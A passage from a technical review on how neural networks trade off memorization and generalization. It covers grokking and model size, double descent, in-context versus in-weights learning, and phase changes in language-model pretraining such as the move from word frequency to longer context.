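| 100,000 | 0.55 | 270 | 15,000 |
| 243,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.18 | 79 | 51 |

At 100,000 parameters, the network learns the rule much faster than it memorizes the dataset, although it could store almost twice that much data. The two take the same time at a little below 250,000 parameters, and at 300,000 memorization is faster. Tripling the network's size made generalization about 3.4 times faster and memorization about 300 times faster.

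The larger network still learns the rule sooner, in 79 epochs compared with 270 for the small one that generalizes "immediately". Grokking is a delay relative to the network's own memorization, so a network that groks can still be the better choice if only the rule matters.

Generalization takes more training steps on bigger tables, with the number of steps growing approximately as $p^{1.55}$. The exponent on $p$ is negative when time is measured in epochs because the training set grows roughly as $p^2$, so each epoch contains more steps.

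The 15,000 in the first row is probably too low. In longer runs on random labels, two networks with about 114,000 parameters needed 10,400 and 11,700 epochs, while the law gives 5,500. Two with about 99,000 parameters had not finished after 30,000. The law underestimates such cases at least partly because it was fitted only to runs that finished within 5,000 epochs, which excluded more than half of the memorization runs in the fitting range.

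The last row is also uncertain, because the memorization law was fitted only to networks with $f$ above 0.22. Song and Ye fitted a second version to a wider range and got $12.1\,e^{11.1f}$. With that version, memorization at 300,000 parameters takes about 93 epochs instead of 51, so memorization no longer comes first there, and the crossing moves to about 380,000 parameters. The evidence that a crossing exists is much stronger than the evidence for its exact location.

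### Why a nearly full network memorizes slowly

Song and Ye suggest that examples interfere with one another. The examples share the same weights, so an update that stores a new answer tends to damage old ones, and keeping the old answers intact cancels part of the update. Suppose each of $n$ stored examples rules out $c$ of the $P$ directions in which the weights can move, and that these directions are random. The share of the update's squared length that survives is then, on average,

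$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{P}\right)^n \approx e^{-nc/P}$$

If learning slows in proportion, memorization time grows as $e^{nc/P}$, which has the same form as the fitted law because $n/P$ is proportional to $f$.

One natural choice for $c$ is the number of wrong labels the right one has to outscore, which is 114 for $p = 113$. With 6,328 examples, less than a thousandth of the update survives at 100,000 parameters, and about 9% survives at 300,000. Over the ten primes, this choice predicts a $\gamma$ between 11.6 and 15.4, close to the fitted values of 11.1 and 15.5. The match is encouraging, but Song and Ye made the comparison after seeing the fitted law, and nobody has measured how many directions an example blocks in a transformer.

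Noise from small batches seems to worsen the interference. In a separate analysis, $\gamma$ fell from 17.6 to 7.2 when each training step used the full dataset instead of a batch of 512. How sensitive memorization is to model size therefore depends on batch size, and the crossover time in diffusion models may depend on it too.

The generalization law has no comparable explanation, and Song and Ye could not derive its exponent of 1.11. In a simpler network with a known general solution, they found that size had far less effect on generalization time, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.27 in network width.

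### Does the crossing predict where grokking begins?

For each prime, Song and Ye compared the size at which the two measured curves cross with the size at which grokking began, and found a rank correlation of 0.988. This alone is weak evidence, because both sizes rise with $p$, and any quantity that rises with $p$ would have correlated strongly. Better evidence is that adding the crossing size improved a prediction based on $p$ alone, as well as one based on the size at which $f = 1$. Adding $p$ to a prediction based on the crossing size made no detectable difference. These results rest on ten data points, and the predictor is not fully independent of what it predicts, because the generalization time and the delay come from the same training runs.

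The crossing is also consistently higher than the model size at which grokking began. Over the ten primes, grokking began at a median of about 32% below the crossing of the measured curves and about 46% below the crossing of the fitted laws.

The case of $p = 113$ suggests a reason. Networks with 146,000 parameters took about 800 epochs to fit the random labels, while the fitted law predicts that learning the rule takes about 175, so memorization should have finished much later. Yet in all ten runs on the real task, training accuracy reached its threshold first, by at least three epochs. The network can't have stored the whole training set in that time. More likely, a partly formed rule answered most of the equations, and the network had to memorize only the rest. The random-label test doesn't measure this partial memorization, and Song and Ye acknowledge that they did not isolate the two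 processes.

The gap changes with the training setup. For modular addition and multiplication, grokking began about 60% below the crossing. With a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 1.0, it began almost 80% below.

Two of the checks were inconclusive. Song and Ye could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 2 of 25 cases when they varied depth from two to ten layers, and in 5 of 15 when they varied the scale of the starting weights. The lack of evidence on starting weights matters more for the theory, because these weights strongly affect learning speed in most of the models described so far.

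In the weight decay experiments with $p = 113$, generalization time was inversely proportional to weight decay raised to the power 0.51. *Omnigrok* predicted an exponent of 1, and the networks that learned addition and multiplication together came close to that over part of their range. Song and Ye suspect that normalization layers, which rescale the signal inside the network, weaken the effect of weight decay, but their experiments don't settle the question.

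### Is there a table too large for grokking?

The two laws also imply that grokking should vanish for large enough primes. A larger table requires a larger network for fast memorization, but a network of that size also generalizes very fast. As $p$ rises, the range of network sizes in which memorization comes first therefore narrows. According to the fitted laws, this range disappears at $p \approx 168$, for a network of about 1.8 million parameters. Above that threshold, networks of every size should learn the rule first. Resampling the ten primes gives an interval from 149 to 193 for the threshold.

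Song and Ye tested this on primes up to 199. The range of sizes with consistent grokking did narrow, and no network they tried at 193, 197 or 199 showed a delay in all ten runs. But they found five cases beyond the predicted limit, three at $p = 173$ and one each at 181 and 191. When they measured the two times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the curves crossed at all six, though the laws predicted they would not.

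Song and Ye count a network as grokking only if all ten runs show a delay, which makes the disappearance look more complete than it is. At $p = 197$, a network of width 316 had a delay in eight of ten runs, but they count it as not grokking. The results therefore support a gradual weakening, with no sharp limit at 168.

A more convincing test was to shrink the dataset while keeping $p = 197$. The network then has less to memorize, so grokking should return and begin at smaller network sizes as the dataset shrinks. With 40%, 30% and 25% of the table, grokking began at about 760,000, 210,000 and 110,000 parameters, respectively.

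Taken literally, the laws also imply that very large networks again learn the rule before they memorize, because memorization time can't fall below $B$, about three epochs, while generalization time keeps falling. For $p = 113$, this second crossing would be at about 5 million parameters. That is far outside the range of the fit, and Song and Ye say the data do not establish the crossing.

### With little data, size also changes the final outcome

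Song and Ye trained on half the table, which is enough for all but the smallest networks to learn the rule eventually. On smaller training sets, the network's size can also determine whether it ever generalizes. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on 2,000 to 5,000 of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 and varied the width from 4 to 100.

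Wider networks could store more random labels, as expected, and they also needed fewer sums to learn the rule. A network of width 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 sums, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. In Varma and colleagues' terms, the critical dataset size falls as the network grows.

Together, these two trends can make a medium-sized network the worst choice. With 2,600 sums:

- Very small networks could not store the whole training set. They memorized part of it and then learned some of the rule, because that was the only way to reduce the remaining loss.
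- Networks of width 24 to 40 could store everything, and for them memorization was the cheaper solution. Their accuracy on unseen sums was near zero.
- Wider networks began to generalize again, because the rule had become cheaper relative to memorization.

Performance on unseen data therefore rose, fell and rose again with size, a pattern known as double descent. With 4,000 or 5,000 sums the dip disappeared, and larger networks did consistently better.

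The total size of the weights rose when the very small networks started to generalize and fell when the large ones grokked. This is some evidence that the small and large networks generalize for different reasons. It fits an account in which the small networks learn the rule because they run out of capacity to memorize, and the large ones because weight decay favours the rule.

These results are consistent with the immediate generalization in Song and Ye's medium-sized networks. When such a network trains on half the table, memorization has no lasting advantage, so the only question is which solution the network learns first. When it trains on a fifth of the table, as in the example of 2,600 sums, memorization can be the asymptotically preferred solution, and in that case the network won't keep the rule, however quickly it learns it.

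Huang and colleagues also mixed the sums with subtraction problems that had random answers. Networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger before they generalized well on addition. The researchers argue that the random answers force the network to keep memorizing, so it needs a lot of additional capacity before it will form a rule for addition. They suggest that this could be one reason why some abilities appear only in large language models, which also have many unrelated facts to store. The experiment is suggestive, but it used only arithmetic, and they reported the best of three runs for each size.

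### Larger language models memorize faster

Language models show the same effect of size on memorization. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted a word of training text as memorized if it was the model's top prediction. Larger models needed fewer passes through the text to memorize 90% of it, even when all sizes used the same learning rate. The one exception was among models that fill in hidden words, trained on a small corpus. The smaller ones memorized faster up to about 60% of the text and slower after that.

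Their measure has a weakness, since a model that knows the language well can predict a word correctly without having memorized it. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by using random binary strings, and found that larger transformers memorized these faster too. By the time they introduced a new set of strings, their largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, had become good enough at memorizing to learn some of them after a single presentation.

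That result also complicates the law $T_{\text{mem}} = B e^{\gamma f}$. According to the interference account, storing more data slows further memorization. In Nguyen and colleagues' networks, practice at memorizing made later memorization faster, and larger networks kept improving for longer. Both effects could operate at once, with the benefit of practice outweighing the interference while the network has plenty of spare capacity.

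Studies of bigger models also mostly find that memorization gets faster with size. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones needed fewer exposures to reproduce a text word for word. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with up to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of 200 documents after six passes, while two with 70 billion memorized 47% and 67%. A model with 405 billion memorized more slowly than those with 70 billion, which the researchers attribute to using the same training settings for every size.

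Training settings can even reverse the apparent trend. *TRAP* (2026) describes a comparison in which a model with 1 billion parameters seemed to memorize less than one with 70 million. The larger model had been trained with a learning rate ten times lower, as is common for larger models, so the comparison was between learning rates, not sizes.

### Faster memorization does not decide the winner

If a larger model reaches both solutions faster by the same factor, their order stays the same. This is roughly what happened in the diffusion models of Bonnaire and colleagues, where the time to reach each solution was inversely proportional to width. In modular division, memorization sped up much more than generalization. The effect of size isn't always consistent in direction either. In the Omniglot experiments, changing the depth didn't clearly affect how quickly in-context learning faded.

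In one case described in *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026), size seems to favour memorization in language models. The researchers made up eight entities, grouped them into categories by shared properties, and mixed sentences about them into the training text of existing models. One property appeared with only one member of a pair, and they tested whether the model would extend it to the other member more readily than it extended properties from other categories.

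Models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters received the same facts for the same number of steps. The larger ones memorized the facts faster but extended properties less strongly from one entity to a second in the same category. The researchers suggest that a model that can store each fact quickly gains less from learning the categories. The larger models may also score lower on this test because they have learned more exactly which entity the property belongs to, since the training text never says that the second entity has it. The facts were in the training data for only 5,000 steps, which is too short to show whether the larger models would have caught up.

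Size can also help a network learn a solution that it picks up slowly because the solution is rarely useful. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) analyse a linear network that learns a mixture of tasks and has room for $N$ features. The network reaches its lowest loss when it keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, which is how often a task occurs multiplied by how much the feature helps with it.

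Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and has features worth 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, while a rare task makes up 1% and has one feature worth 1. The rare feature has a utility of 0.01, which falls between the ninth common feature's 0.0122 and the tenth's 0.0099. A network with room for only nine features therefore leaves out the rare one, however long it trains, while a network with room for ten includes it.

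Small networks learned the rare task each time it appeared, then lost it as updates for common tasks overwrote it. In larger networks, the common tasks were already well learned and produced only weak updates, so progress on the rare task could accumulate. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters behaved similarly, and only the larger ones learned tasks that were both rare and complex.

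A network benefits from learning both rare and common tasks, whereas a rule competes with memorized answers. But the same mechanism could protect any slowly learned solution that smaller networks keep overwriting. It would protect rarely seen facts as well as rarely used rules, so it doesn't favour generalization in particular.

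## Do the models hold beyond the tasks they were built on?

Researchers built most of these race models on one or two small tasks each. The models tend to share four assumptions:

- Each solution has its own part of the network, so two solutions affect each other only through the loss.
- The network adds the outputs of the parts, or mixes them with a gate.
- Each part computes the same thing throughout training, and only its strength changes.
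- There are two solutions, and one of them is learned faster.

### Either solution can come first

In the Omniglot experiments, in-context learning (ICL) came first and later gave way to a solution that relied on stored labels. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, found a task with the opposite order. They trained four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps on two tasks:

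- **Characters.** The network sees two Omniglot drawings labeled 0 or 1, then a third drawing to label. One of the two examples shows the same character as the third, so the network can copy its label or recall a stored one.
- **Sine waves.** The network sees ten points on a wave and has to predict its height at another position. It can work out the wave from the points, which is ICL, or answer from a wave stored in its weights, which is in-weights learning (IWL).

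Ku and colleagues controlled how reliable the examples were and how quickly the right answers changed during training. To find out which solution the network was using, they used examples that contradicted the current training answers, much like the swapped-label test.

When the characters' labels never changed, the network began with in-context learning and shifted towards in-weight learning. When the wave changed moderately from step to step, it began with in-weight learning and later switched to in-context learning.

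In both tasks, the networks ended up preferring the more accurate solution. If 5% of the example labels are wrong, a network that only copies them cannot get its average loss below about 0.20, while one that has stored the correct labels can get close to zero. In the wave task, the amplitude and phase varied around their averages with about a third of their full spread, so a single stored wave was usually roughly right but rarely exact. Using the ten points gave a better answer.

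To compare learning speeds, the researchers trained the network in settings that each strongly favored one solution and added up the loss over each run. A solution that reduces the loss sooner has a smaller total. In-context learning had the smaller total for characters, and in-weights learning had the smaller total for waves. These totals correctly predicted which solution would appear first in separate runs where both were useful, although this is close to saying that the faster solution comes first.

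Ku and colleagues then sped up IWL by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which made the labels much quicker to memorize. The network started with IWL and switched to ICL later, the reverse of the order on the same task with 1,623 characters.

This is good evidence about which solution comes first, but weaker evidence about why the takeover happened. In these runs, each character's label flipped about once every 2,000 steps, and the learning rate fell during training. A lower learning rate makes a network worse at replacing outdated labels, so IWL may have become less useful towards the end, which alone could have caused the switch to ICL.

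One result seems to conflict with the earlier Omniglot work. When the example labels were always right, the network still strongly preferred ICL after 50,000 steps, even though the labels never changed. But in 2023 Singh and colleagues trained most of their networks for 50 million steps, a thousand times longer, so ICL might have faded here too with more training.

### Fading does not require induction heads

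ICL in the Markov-chain transformer depends on a two-step induction head, so it might fade because of something peculiar to that mechanism. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* rules this out with a task that a one-layer transformer can learn without an induction head.

The training set consists of $D$ urns, each with its own mix of ball types. Each sequence consists of random draws from one urn, and the network predicts the next ball. The order of the draws carries no information, so the general rule only has to count the balls of each type. A memorizing network infers which of the $D$ urns the balls probably came from and uses that urn's stored mix.

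With 256 urns, predictions for new urns first improved and then got worse as the network moved towards memorization. The same thing happened in linear regression with 64 training tasks and in a classification task with 512 items. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also reports that in-context learning rose early and declined slowly when each context contained 30 labeled examples from five classes.

The urn study explains these takeovers without referring to parts of a network at all. It treats training as a gradual accumulation of evidence by a learner that starts with a bias towards simple solutions. The crossover time is

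$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-q)}$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is and $\Delta K$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing a program for each solution, including any stored data, and raising the compressed size to a fitted power. The constants $\gamma$ and $q$ are also fitted, and $q$ reflects how quickly further training yields diminishing returns.

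If $q$ is 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity penalty or halving the loss advantage quadruples the crossover time. Adding urns raises the penalty, because the memorizer has more mixes to store, and shrinks the advantage, because the general rule does almost as well as the memorizer on a more varied training set. The crossover time should therefore grow faster than the number of urns, and it did.

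This formula fits the outputs very well, but it has no term for how fast each mechanism is learned. Gibson and colleagues roughly doubled a diversity threshold by slowing one attention pattern's gradient, which changes neither the loss nor the program length of either solution. The formula could fit that result only with new constants. It also doesn't apply at the very beginning of training, before the network's predictions are close to any mixture of the two solutions.

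### Some networks move between more than two solutions

A two-solution model can be too coarse for the Markov-chain task, which has four strategies. 1-Gen and 2-Gen count states and transitions in the context, respectively, while 1-Mem and 2-Mem use those counts to recognize a stored chain. At moderate diversity, Park and colleagues found that the network started with memorization, moved to generalization and then slowly returned to memorization. The late memorizing strategy uses transitions and is better than the early one, but a test that only distinguished memorization from generalization would make it look like the old solution had returned.

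Park and colleagues' results support the idea that the network mixes solutions that themselves remain fairly stable. The weighted average that matched the network's outputs on training chains also predicted its performance on new chains without refitting, including the later decline. In this analysis, the predictors stay fixed and only their weights change during training. The weights also depend on context length, so a network can favor one strategy for short sequences and another for long ones, and a crossover time measured at 400 states may be wrong for 50.

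Which strategies appear, and in what order, depends heavily on the setup:

| Change to the setup | Effect |
|---|---|
| Embedding four times as wide | 2-Gen needs 16 times as many chains to appear, about 1,000 |
| Two states per chain instead of ten | 2-Gen almost never appears, even with 2,048 chains |
| Each input token also encodes the latest transition | 1-Mem no longer has a phase of its own |
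| Learned position encoding instead of a rotary one | With 128 chains, 2-Gen and 2-Mem appear long after 1-Mem |

Counting chains is a misleading way to measure diversity here, and it makes the two-state result look like an exception to the rule that diverse data favor generalization. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, while a ten-state chain has 90. The 2,048 two-state chains contain 4,096 numbers to memorize, fewer than the 5,760 in 64 ten-state chains. Diversity is probably comparable across tasks only if it is measured by how much a model would have to store.

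A good match to a weighted average of outputs does not show that each prediction comes from a separate part of the network, since the same components might contribute to several predictions.

### Two solutions with a shared second layer

The strongest evidence against separate parts comes from the two-layer attention-only network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025. As training continues, in-context learning (ICL) in this network gives way to a hybrid strategy that uses both stored labels and context.

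In both solutions, the second layer finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. The first layer determines how the second layer chooses the label. For ICL, first-layer heads attend from each label to the drawing before it, so the label carries information about its drawing. For the hybrid, the heads attend from each label to itself, and the second layer picks the label the network learned to associate with the character.

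Two experiments with saved checkpoints located the takeover:

- The researchers replaced the second layer at every checkpoint with its version from the end of training. After the initial plateau, the network behaved almost as before, and ICL still rose and fell.
- They froze the first layer and the embedding at a chosen checkpoint and combined them with later versions of the second layer. The network's behavior barely changed after that point.

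In both results, the takeover happens in the first layer. This contradicts two of the assumptions: that each solution has its own part and that each part keeps doing the same thing.

### The slower solution can help the faster one appear

On data that only ICL could solve, this network needed a trained second layer to learn ICL quickly. But that layer came from a run in which ICL had already appeared, so ICL itself might have shaped it. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve. Second layers taken from this network after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still allowed ICL to develop quickly. Layers taken earlier or later did not, presumably because they were too undeveloped or too specialized.

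This means a race model has to account for one solution helping another. In the additive model, removing the slow solution should always help the fast one. In this network, the slow solution builds a component that the fast one needs, and the fast one then finishes first because it has less left to learn. A developer who removed every opportunity to memorize in order to get ICL might therefore end up with no ICL. Timing each solution by itself can also give the wrong order. Ku and colleagues' comparison of total losses would probably have ranked ICL as slower than the hybrid here, yet ICL came first on the normal training data.

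ICL does not seem to help the hybrid develop in turn. Singh and colleagues blocked ICL by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the preceding token, and the hybrid developed at about the usual time. This result also fits the additive model somewhat poorly. In that model, a working ICL solution can slow memorization more than a hundredfold, so the hybrid should appear much earlier when ICL is blocked. But ICL leaves more error in this task because matching two different drawings is imperfect, which may explain some of the difference.

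Singh and colleagues reproduced the main pattern with four vectors, trained by gradient descent on the loss

$$(E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{rival}} + \alpha\lVert\mathbf a\rVert^2\lVert\mathbf d\rVert^2$$

ICL consists of the vectors $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$, and its rival of $\mathbf d$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$. A solution's output contains every product of one entry from each of its three vectors. $E_{\text{ICL}}$ and $E_{\text{rival}}$ are the squared distances of the two outputs from their fixed targets. Each solution works only if all three of its vectors are right, so progress on the shared $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf c$ helps both. The last term represents the conflict over the first layer.

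The constant $\mu$ gives ICL a worse final loss than its rival. If ICL is perfect and $\mathbf d$ is zero, the loss is still $\mu$ times the size of the rival's target, whereas a perfect rival with $\mathbf a$ at zero reduces the loss to zero. In simulations, $\mathbf a$ had 20 entries and $\mathbf d$ had 160, which made the rival slower to learn. ICL's vector grew quickly and later shrank to zero. With $\mu = 0$, ICL permanently beat the rival. This result suggested training the real networks on exact copies of the drawing, which made ICL last.

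While ICL was forming in the toy model, the rival also got slightly worse for a short time, an effect nobody had built into the model. The researchers then found the same brief worsening in the transformer's loss. They don't fully understand its cause.

Even this model doesn't explain all of Singh and colleagues' results. When they trained a version of the network with MLP layers on 12,800 characters with five drawings each, ICL faded and then came back. It isn't obvious how a race between two solutions with fixed final preferences could produce that. Partly for this reason, they restricted their main analysis to networks without MLPs.

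### Staged learning in a gridworld

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, looked for similar transitions in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. They trained a 15-layer convolutional network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one run, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The network's policy changed in three stages:

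1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

At each transition, regret (the shortfall from the best possible average reward) dropped quickly while an estimate of the policy's complexity rose. The estimate is higher when fewer nearby settings of the weights do about equally well.

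The theory behind the experiment again weighs complexity against performance. For an idealized Bayesian learner, the number of episodes $n^*$ at which a complex policy overtakes a simple one satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{extra complexity}}{\text{reduction in regret}}$$

With an extra complexity of 30, the crossover comes at about 2,300 episodes if the reduction in regret is 0.1, and at about 5,100 if it is 0.05. Elliott and colleagues use the formula for qualitative predictions about gradient descent, because its exact relation to ordinary training is an open problem.

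The results support the order from simple to complex policies in a new setting, but they don't show two separate parts competing, because the later policies could be refinements of the first. The complexity estimate fell gradually during the final stage, when the mouse's behavior hardly changed, so a network can reorganize a solution internally without one solution visibly replacing another.

Reinforcement learning also breaks the race models' usually unstated assumption that the training signal does not depend on which solution controls the network's behavior. In supervised training, the examples that the early solution gets wrong usually produce the strongest updates, but in this gridworld, an episode without a reward produces no update. A mouse that only moves up and left never finds cheese below it or to its right, so those episodes can't teach it a better policy. An early solution could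 therefore block a better one by never collecting the experience needed to learn it.

### What carries over and what needs refitting

The order in which solutions appear has carried over best to other tasks. Across characters, sine waves, urns, regression and Markov chains, a solution that is quick to learn often dominates early and later gives way to one with a lower final loss. Researchers have to work out separately for each task which solution is learned quickly and which has the lower final loss. The direction of the diversity effect has also held up well. When there are more items to memorize, generalization usually appears earlier relative to memorization or lasts longer.

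There is less evidence for two-peaked outcomes, in which nearly identical networks near a threshold either acquire a solution early or not at all. Nguyen and Reddy saw this in a one-layer transformer, and Gibson and colleagues saw it in a two-layer one, but the two groups share an author. In the 2025 Omniglot network, different starting weights changed only when the takeover happened. This doesn't contradict the prediction, which applies only near a threshold.

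The values measured on one task do not carry over to others. Measured exponents for memorization time range from 0.7 to 1.14, and diversity thresholds range from about 94 Markov chains to about 10,000 labeled items. Changing only the network's width can move a threshold by a factor of 16.

In the urn study, the same formula worked for 72 combinations of task, context length, input dimension and network width, with 11 training runs for each. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average. But the researchers fitted three constants separately for each combination, and one of them fell exponentially as the MLP got wider. In three of the classification setups, they also had to multiply the general solution's program size by five to get a good fit.

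The researchers fitted the formula's constants on 80% of the checkpoints and tested them on the rest, so the accuracy applies mainly to dataset sizes and training times within the range those checkpoints covered. Two much longer runs, with 256 and 512 urns and up to 10 million steps, moved towards memorization more slowly than the formula predicted. The researchers attribute this to their learning-rate schedule, whose effect seemed to wear off late in training.

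## Do language models replace early solutions during pretraining?

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. It involves thousands of overlapping skills instead of one task with two known solutions. For a change during pretraining to count as the kind of takeover that race models describe, it should meet four criteria:

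1. Tests can tell two solutions apart.
2. The early solution declines while training loss keeps falling.
3. A change inside the network accounts for the decline.
4. The timing shifts with the data or the size of the model as a race model predicts.

No study of pretraining checkpoints seems to meet all four so far. Evidence of an internal change is usually the weakest part, and without it three different processes can look alike:

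- Replacement, in which the part of the network behind the early solution shrinks or loses control of the output.
- Refinement, in which the same part stays and gets better at its job.
- Addition, in which the early part keeps working and later parts correct or extend its output.

A short calculation shows how easily addition can pass for replacement. Suppose an early part of the model gives each possible next word a score $u$, and a later part adds an unrelated score $v$ that varies $s$ times as much. The correlation between the total score and $u$ is then

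$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

This is 1 before the later part develops, 0.71 when the two parts vary equally, and 0.45 when the later part varies twice as much. The output resembles the early solution less and less, even though the early part hasn't changed.

Most of the evidence comes from two families of models whose developers published checkpoints and training data. Pythia models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. OLMo-2 models have 1 to 32 billion parameters and trained on trillions of tokens.

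### From word frequency to longer context

A unigram prediction ignores the context and gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. A bigram prediction also takes the preceding word into account, so "York" becomes likely after "New". *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared the predictions of four kinds of network with both. All four first moved towards the unigram predictions, then away from them towards the bigram predictions, and then away from those too. Predictions for some words got worse during this process. For example, the probability one network gave "lollipop" shifted towards the word's overall frequency, which is lower than the probability it would get from a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

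The pattern holds across model sizes and architectures. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints, including some from every size of Pythia and from two non-transformer architectures. The models' predictions correlated most strongly first with the frequencies of single words, then with those of two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. As the correlation with each longer sequence length rose, the correlations with shorter ones fell.

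The researchers also predicted the models' log-probabilities from word frequency, five-word statistics and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. When word frequency mattered most, these three predictors explained 86% to 98% of the variation. Later in training they explained less, but still at least half, even in the largest models. The models never fully stopped relying on word frequency, and gave common words more probability than the five-word statistics justified.

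Model size did not affect timing consistently. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the smaller one went through them earlier. Size more clearly affected how far the early pattern declined, with smaller models staying closer to word frequency.

A language model may still contain the bigram solution after its output stops resembling it. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for subnetworks, small sets of weights that make bigram predictions when most of the other weights are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings (the tables that represent each token as a list of numbers) were enough. The surprisal of these subnetworks (the negative log-probability they gave to the actual next token) had a correlation of 0.96 with bigram surprisal, compared with 0.63 for the full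 model. If the parts of the model simply added their scores, the rest of the model would only have to vary about 1.2 times as much as the bigram part to lower the correlation to 0.63.

The bigram subnetwork was at its best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model had most resembled a bigram predictor. The subnetwork was still improving while the full model's output was moving away from bigram predictions. With 500,000 weights, its correlation fell only slightly afterwards, from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that later in training the model partly reuses these weights for more nuanced predictions.

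The search can also find subnetworks that imitate bigrams in a network with random weights, though less well, so finding one is weak evidence by itself. Deleting the subnetwork from a trained model drastically worsened the model's predictions, which is better evidence. The later model therefore seems to still depend on the early solution, and training seems mostly to have added to that solution rather than replaced it.

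### Comparing countries

Models also rely on word frequency first in a more specific task. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil has the larger area. OLMo-2's training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model that picks the more frequent name answers France. A model can also pick the first name every time, pick the last name every time, or compare the areas.

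At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from frequency, position and the true values. They then measured how much worse the regression got when they left out each of the three. They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text, mixed with different amounts of sentences that stated correct comparisons:

| Share of comparison sentences | What best predicted the model's choices |
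|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position for the rest of training |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then true values, which began to matter around step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then true values within the first 1,000 steps |

The influence of frequency peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000 in every case. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase was weaker and the correct solution came earlier. A race model predicts both effects, since more comparison sentences speed up the slower solution, and even frequencies weaken the signal for the faster one. But the text with even frequencies came from different documents, which could have differed in other ways too.

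OLMo-2 models showed the same order without any added sentences. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never got past the position phase. The 13-billion-parameter model began to use true values after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. The researchers tested the largest model on 18 versions of the task. At its first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency best predicted its answers in 15 of them. These included eight of the nine versions that ask for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The early answers therefore don't seem to reflect partial knowledge of the facts.

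This study has the best evidence on timing of all the checkpoint studies, but it has none on what happened inside the models, and Chan and colleagues leave the mechanisms to future work. The frequency bias also never disappeared from the small models. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. Frequency may have kept contributing to the output while something stronger outweighed it.

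The position phase is also hard to explain as a race. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so always picking the first name is right exactly half the time. Picking the more frequent country should do better on questions about which country is larger, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more. Position therefore replaced frequency despite being the worse solution for these questions. Either position helps elsewhere in the training text, or frequency declined for an unrelated reason.

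### Attention heads that change function

Other work follows individual attention heads, including induction heads, the copying mechanism from the Markov-chain transformer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads are a major source of in-context learning (ICL) in general. According to Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), that paper found that models abruptly get better at using context after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, when induction heads form.

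*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples, such as giving a word's opposite. Inserting this representation into a prompt with scrambled examples can make the model perform the task anyway.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads around step 16,000 (32 billion tokens). Many of the function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction.

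They also disabled heads to see which ones affected accuracy. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. Disabling induction heads that had little function-vector activity reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, at least in models with more than 1 billion parameters.

This looks like replacement at the level of single heads, but more like addition for the model as a whole, because the average score of the strongest induction heads stayed level or fell only slightly. Those heads also still mattered for another measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling them reduced this gap more than disabling function-vector heads did.

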